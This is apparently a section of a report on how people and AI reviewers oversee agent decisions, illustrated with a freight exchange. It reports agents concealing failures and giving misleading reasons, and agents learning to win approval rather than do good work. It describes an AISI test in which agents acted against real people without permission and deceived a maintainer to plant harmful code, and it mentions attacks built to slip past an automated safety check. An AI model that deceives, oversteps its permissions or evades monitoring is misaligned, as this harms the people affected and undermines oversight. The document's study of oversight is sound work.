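Once a trigger sends a decision to a reviewer, review helps if the reviewer stops harmful proposals and leaves good ones alone. Both people and AI models can fail at either. Many organisations already depend on people for this work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% of 86 agent systems in use relied mainly on human evaluation.

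### How often people refuse a dangerous request

For a long time, the coding agent Claude Code asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these constant requests lead to approval fatigue. Users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

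To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

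An automated check, which uses an AI model to screen each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused only six commands that the check allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total only to 943. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. The test also used only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the check blocks harmless ones.

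People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

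Part of the difference may be that unwanted actions were common in Yan's study, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of each action and responded to its consequences. They blocked 79% of attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of calls to the airport to confirm a flight. Some participants may have wanted the call, so some approvals may not have been mistakes.

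Claude Code's users also seem to review larger proposals more carefully. They rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People can reject a plan because they prefer another, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught errors. Still, the difference is mildly encouraging for the freight exchange, where the approver would see a new routing rule or payment provider as a whole proposal.

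### Confidence in work that looks finished

Even a reviewer who is not tired can trust an agent's work too much. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

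Participants found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair. People readily noticed errors that made the checks fail.

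A clearer display may not solve this problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, with 12 participants in each. In the last study, a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

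Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect such over-trust to automation bias and warn that training could make it worse. If developers count approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers who approve quickly will reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. Agents could then get better at obtaining approval without getting better at the work. The argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements of this effect.

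### Loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing automated work erodes the skills that oversight requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described what she called an irony of automation. Machines take over routine work and leave the rare, difficult cases to people, who need the routine work to stay in practice.

The most direct evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI aid for other examinations. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker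 connectivity between brain regions, but that study did not test whether the participants could oversee an agent.

Expertise seems to matter for catching errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. If the exchange's approvers stop arranging transport themselves, they could slowly lose the knowledge that makes their approval useful, and people might not notice until a bad proposal arrived.

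### Decisions spread over many agents

In all these experiments, each person judged the work of one agent, but a decision on the exchange may pass through several. Suppose the furniture company's agent proposes the southern port because a helper reported delays in the north. The helper got its figures from the fruit importer's agent, which had copied them from last month's records. The proposal and each agent's log look sound. To discover that the figures are out of date, the approver has to trace them through the records of three agents and two owners.

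Mitchell and colleagues explain why oversight is hard even within one system. The plans, messages and tool calls are long, appear quickly and are scattered across components that can change or disappear. A person may be unable to find out even something as simple as why an agent changed its plan. Reviewers can't safely rely on an agent's own summary instead, since agents sometimes conceal failures or give reasons that do not match what drove their actions. Reid and colleagues add that human overseers can be overwhelmed when agents act faster than people can intervene. METR's investigators also had more records of the Hugging Face attack than they could read themselves.

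In case (c), where agents rush to one carrier, the approver would learn more from a minute with a chart of bookings per carrier than from reading the logs of 300 agents, which would take 25 hours at five minutes per log. For a proposed rule, the exchange should record the source and date of every important figure, so that the approver can check the figure against its source instead of reconstructing the agents' conversation.

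### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests

People do sometimes stop an AI agent's serious attempt to cause harm. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

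AISI had not appointed the maintainer as an overseer. A student outside the project had examined the code and warned the maintainer about it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer therefore had information that did not come from the agent, and was deciding on one unusual request rather than the fiftieth in a row. These conditions are close to what supporters of human approval want for high-impact decisions.

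One success does not show how often reviewers catch problems. AISI says that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. Its staff learned of the agents' conduct only because general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. By October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of the work it had paused.

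### Fewer reviews

If people tire, sending them more decisions can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who works perfectly up to a capacity of $C$ requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. After a load of $\ell$ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

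With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60% at a load of 45 requests and 20% at 65 or more. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions that software had scored for risk. When this reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only the 64% with the highest risk scores, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions were not reviewed.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows only that extra review can backfire if people tire in this way. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that people do tire, but the testers started at 17%, not 100%. The exchange could cap each approver at ten decisions a day and pass the rest to a deputy. If nobody is free, the software should hold a decision until the next day, because approving it automatically would reward anyone who flooded the queue.

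Agents that reliably identify their own doubtful work would also reduce reviewers' load. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

A lighter load does not guarantee closer attention, though. In Yan's study, one group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then received about 11 requests each instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The cause is uncertain because Yan recruited some of the group with rules separately, and its members saw only the requests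 that their own rules produced. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they monitored an agent depended on trust, perceived risk and available time as well as fatigue.

### Planted errors

An approver who accepts every proposal may be careless or may have received only good ones. Planting known errors among the real requests can show which is true. Mitchell and colleagues call these test items "canaries" and suggest that an approver who misses one could be given a break, different duties or retraining. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

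On the exchange, a planted request might propose sending frozen fish through a port without cold storage. The software must refuse to carry it out even if the approver approves it. With one planted error per working day, the members would have about 20 results after a month. If the approver caught 16, the measured rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the members would need several months of results before comparing two approvers.

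Planted errors may measure attention better than they maintain it. Dissanayake and colleagues studied how often participants fixed a hidden error after meeting an error that made the checks fail. Participants fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in only one of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases involved six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Overall, participants fixed about 39% of hidden errors before they had met an error that made the checks fail and 40% afterwards.

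Feedback might have a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Every participant got the feedback, so practice could also explain the rise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start to work for the score. The members could limit this by using the results to adjust workloads and training, not pay.

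### Independent information and decisions kept for people

An approver who sees only what the proposing agent supplies can check whether the proposal is consistent, but not whether it is true. In the programming experiment, the checks that came with each task passed despite the hidden error. People had to read the code closely or devise their own test to find it. On the exchange, the approver could get delay figures directly from the port and ask the fruit importer whether the southern port has enough cold storage.

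Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. This prevents anchoring, in which people's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see. The approver could read the delay figures, write down a preferred port and then open the agent's proposal. This process would take longer, so the members might use it only for decisions that bind everyone.

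Some decisions can stay with people from the beginning. Anthropic promotes its automated check but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The exchange's members could decide for themselves who may join, what the agents may never do and when trading should restart after a halt. Their consent also matters most for these decisions. Agents could supply options and evidence, but people would compare the options instead of approving a single recommendation.

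People also have to do some of the ordinary work to keep the necessary skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI. An approver might plan one day's shipments by hand each month, which would take a few hours and reveal changes at the ports that were missing from the summaries.

### Broad power to overrule, or an evidence gate

AI reviewers do not tire as people do. Anthropic's automated check blocked dangerous commands at the same rate in short and long sessions. It missed 12% of the attacks that the AI safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But recognising dangerous commands is a narrow task. A reviewer that is allowed to replace any decision it considers inferior can also replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

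Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, which have about 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. Ali ran compressed versions of both on a single Apple computer. They reviewed two kinds of task:

- 96 policy tasks, each with seven possible policies and seven imaginary parties whose preferences are points in space. The chosen policy had to stay within a set distance of one protected party's ideal. Among the policies that met this condition, the best was the one with the smallest total weighted distance from all seven parties.
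- 96 portfolio tasks, each with seven bundles of public projects. The chosen bundle had to stay within a budget and serve enough of a protected group. Among the bundles that met both conditions, the best had the greatest public benefit.

Each model reviewed every task three times, starting from a different proposal each time. One proposal was the best permitted option, one violated a required condition, and one met all the conditions but was not the best option. For each review, the model returned a recommendation and the figures behind it.

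Ali then applied two rules to each response. With broad power, the reviewer's recommendation replaced the proposal whenever software could read the response. With an evidence gate, it replaced the proposal only if the reviewer's figures correctly showed that the proposal violated a condition and that the replacement did not. Since both rules used the same responses, any difference in the results came from the reviewer's authority, not its ability. The table shows the results with broad power, out of 96 proposals in each cell.

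| Task | Model | Correct proposals spoiled | Suboptimal proposals replaced with the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen | 85 | 2 |
| Policy | Mistral | 85 | 6 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | 57 | 49 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | 39 | 84 |

The gate reduces every number in the table to zero because it blocks changes to any proposal that meets the conditions. On the policy tasks, this was almost entirely beneficial. On the portfolio tasks, it also blocked 49 useful improvements by Qwen and 84 by Mistral. When proposals violated a condition, the gate barely affected how many the reviewers replaced with the best option. That number fell by two for Qwen on the portfolio tasks and was unchanged in the other three combinations of task and model.

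Broad power might have done so much damage because the reviewer was always asked for a recommendation, although it could recommend the original proposal. Ali tested this in a follow-up on 48 policy tasks by letting the reviewer explicitly retain the proposal, replace it or escalate the case. The option to retain a proposal was not a dependable safeguard. Qwen now retained all 48 correct proposals, but it also retained 19 of 48 that violated the condition and improved none of the suboptimal ones. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model ever escalated.

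### When the evidence gate helps

Whether the gate improves results overall depends on the proposals that reach the reviewer. Let $\pi_C$, $\pi_V$ and $\pi_U$ be the shares that are correct, in violation, and compliant but suboptimal. For each type, let $\delta$ be the gate's effect on the percentage of cases that end with the best option, compared with broad power. The overall effect is

$$\Delta = \pi_C\,\delta_C + \pi_V\,\delta_V + \pi_U\,\delta_U.$$

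Suppose that 60% of proposals are correct, 10% violate a condition and 30% are suboptimal. With the portfolio results, the effects in percentage points are

$$\text{Qwen: } 0.6(59.4) + 0.1(-2.1) + 0.3(-51.0) \approx 20.1,$$

$$\text{Mistral: } 0.6(40.6) + 0.1(0) + 0.3(-87.5) \approx -1.9.$$

The same gate would help a federation that used Qwen as its reviewer and slightly harm one that used Mistral. If no proposals violate a condition, the gate helps when the correct share exceeds

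$$\frac{|\delta_U|}{\delta_C + |\delta_U|},$$

which is 46.2% for Qwen and 68.3% for Mistral on the portfolio tasks. On the policy tasks, the thresholds are only 2.3% and 6.6%.

The calculation treats every option other than the best one as equally bad. For a federation, a plan that breaks the budget may be far worse than one that is slightly inferior. With equal numbers of the three types of proposal, the gate raised the share of final portfolio choices that met the conditions by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral. Such an increase can justify a gate even when $\Delta$ is negative.

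When the models wrote their own proposals for the policy tasks, Qwen produced eight correct ones and Mistral four. A second copy of Qwen, reviewing with broad power, spoiled seven of the eight correct proposals and corrected two flawed ones. A second copy of Mistral spoiled all four and corrected six. With the gate, Qwen corrected one and spoiled none, while Mistral neither corrected nor spoiled any. These proportions come from one set of prompts, so they do not indicate how often agents in a real federation would propose the best option.

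The experiment used models far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so its error rates are a poor guide to how often the newer models err. Each task also had seven options and an answer that software could compute. On the freight exchange, a gate would suit the objection that a plan books 130 shipments with a carrier that has room for 100. The reviewer could cite the carrier's capacity and propose moving 30 shipments elsewhere, and software could verify both.

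A gate would work less well in the case of the new payment provider, which pays carriers after 30 days. If the members' agreement requires payment within 14 days, the fruit importer's agent can prove a violation. If the agreement sets no payment deadline, the gate would reject the agent's objection, even though the refrigerated carriers may leave. Ali suggests that reviewers could be allowed to correct verifiable violations themselves, while disagreements about which option is better go to a vote, a person or a review that uses more resources. None of these experiments tested that combination.

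### Shared errors and conformity

Members of a panel of AI reviewers can all make the same error, which can limit the panel's advantage over a single reviewer. They may share the error before any discussion, as the overlap among Kohli's AI judges suggests, or they may start with different answers and then conform to a mistaken majority.

Ali cites several studies of conformity. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna found that unguided discussion among copies of the same model can disrupt initially correct reasoning. The group can then vote down a correct answer that one copy had already produced. In their tests, having each agent correct its own work in isolation was more cost-effective. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li found that voting often accounts for more of a group's improvement than debate does.

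Suppose five copies of one model review the new routing rule. Three approve it and two object that the southern port lacks cold storage. After a discussion, all five approve. The final vote hides the objection, which was the most useful information from the review, and looks more reassuring than the original three-to-two split. The exchange should therefore collect each reviewer's answer and reasons before the reviewers see each other's, and keep those first answers in the record that goes to the approver.

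An evidence gate can also protect a lone dissenter. If the agreement requires enough cold storage for all booked fruit, one reviewer can block the rule with figures showing that the port has too little, even if every other reviewer approves it. The decision then depends more on whether the evidence is correct than on the number of votes.

Neither measure helps if no reviewer notices the cold storage. Extra copies of the same model would probably overlook it too, and naming one of them safety lead would not give it the missing knowledge. As with the vote on a payment provider, the members would do better to give the reviewers different information, and they could also add a person who knows the trade.

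The federation's members could test a review panel by giving every reviewer work with the same planted errors. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 10 of 100 errors. If their mistakes were independent, all five would almost never miss the same one. If all five miss the same six, adding similar reviewers is unlikely to help catch errors of that kind. The members can then look at what the six have in common and have a different kind of reviewer check for such errors.
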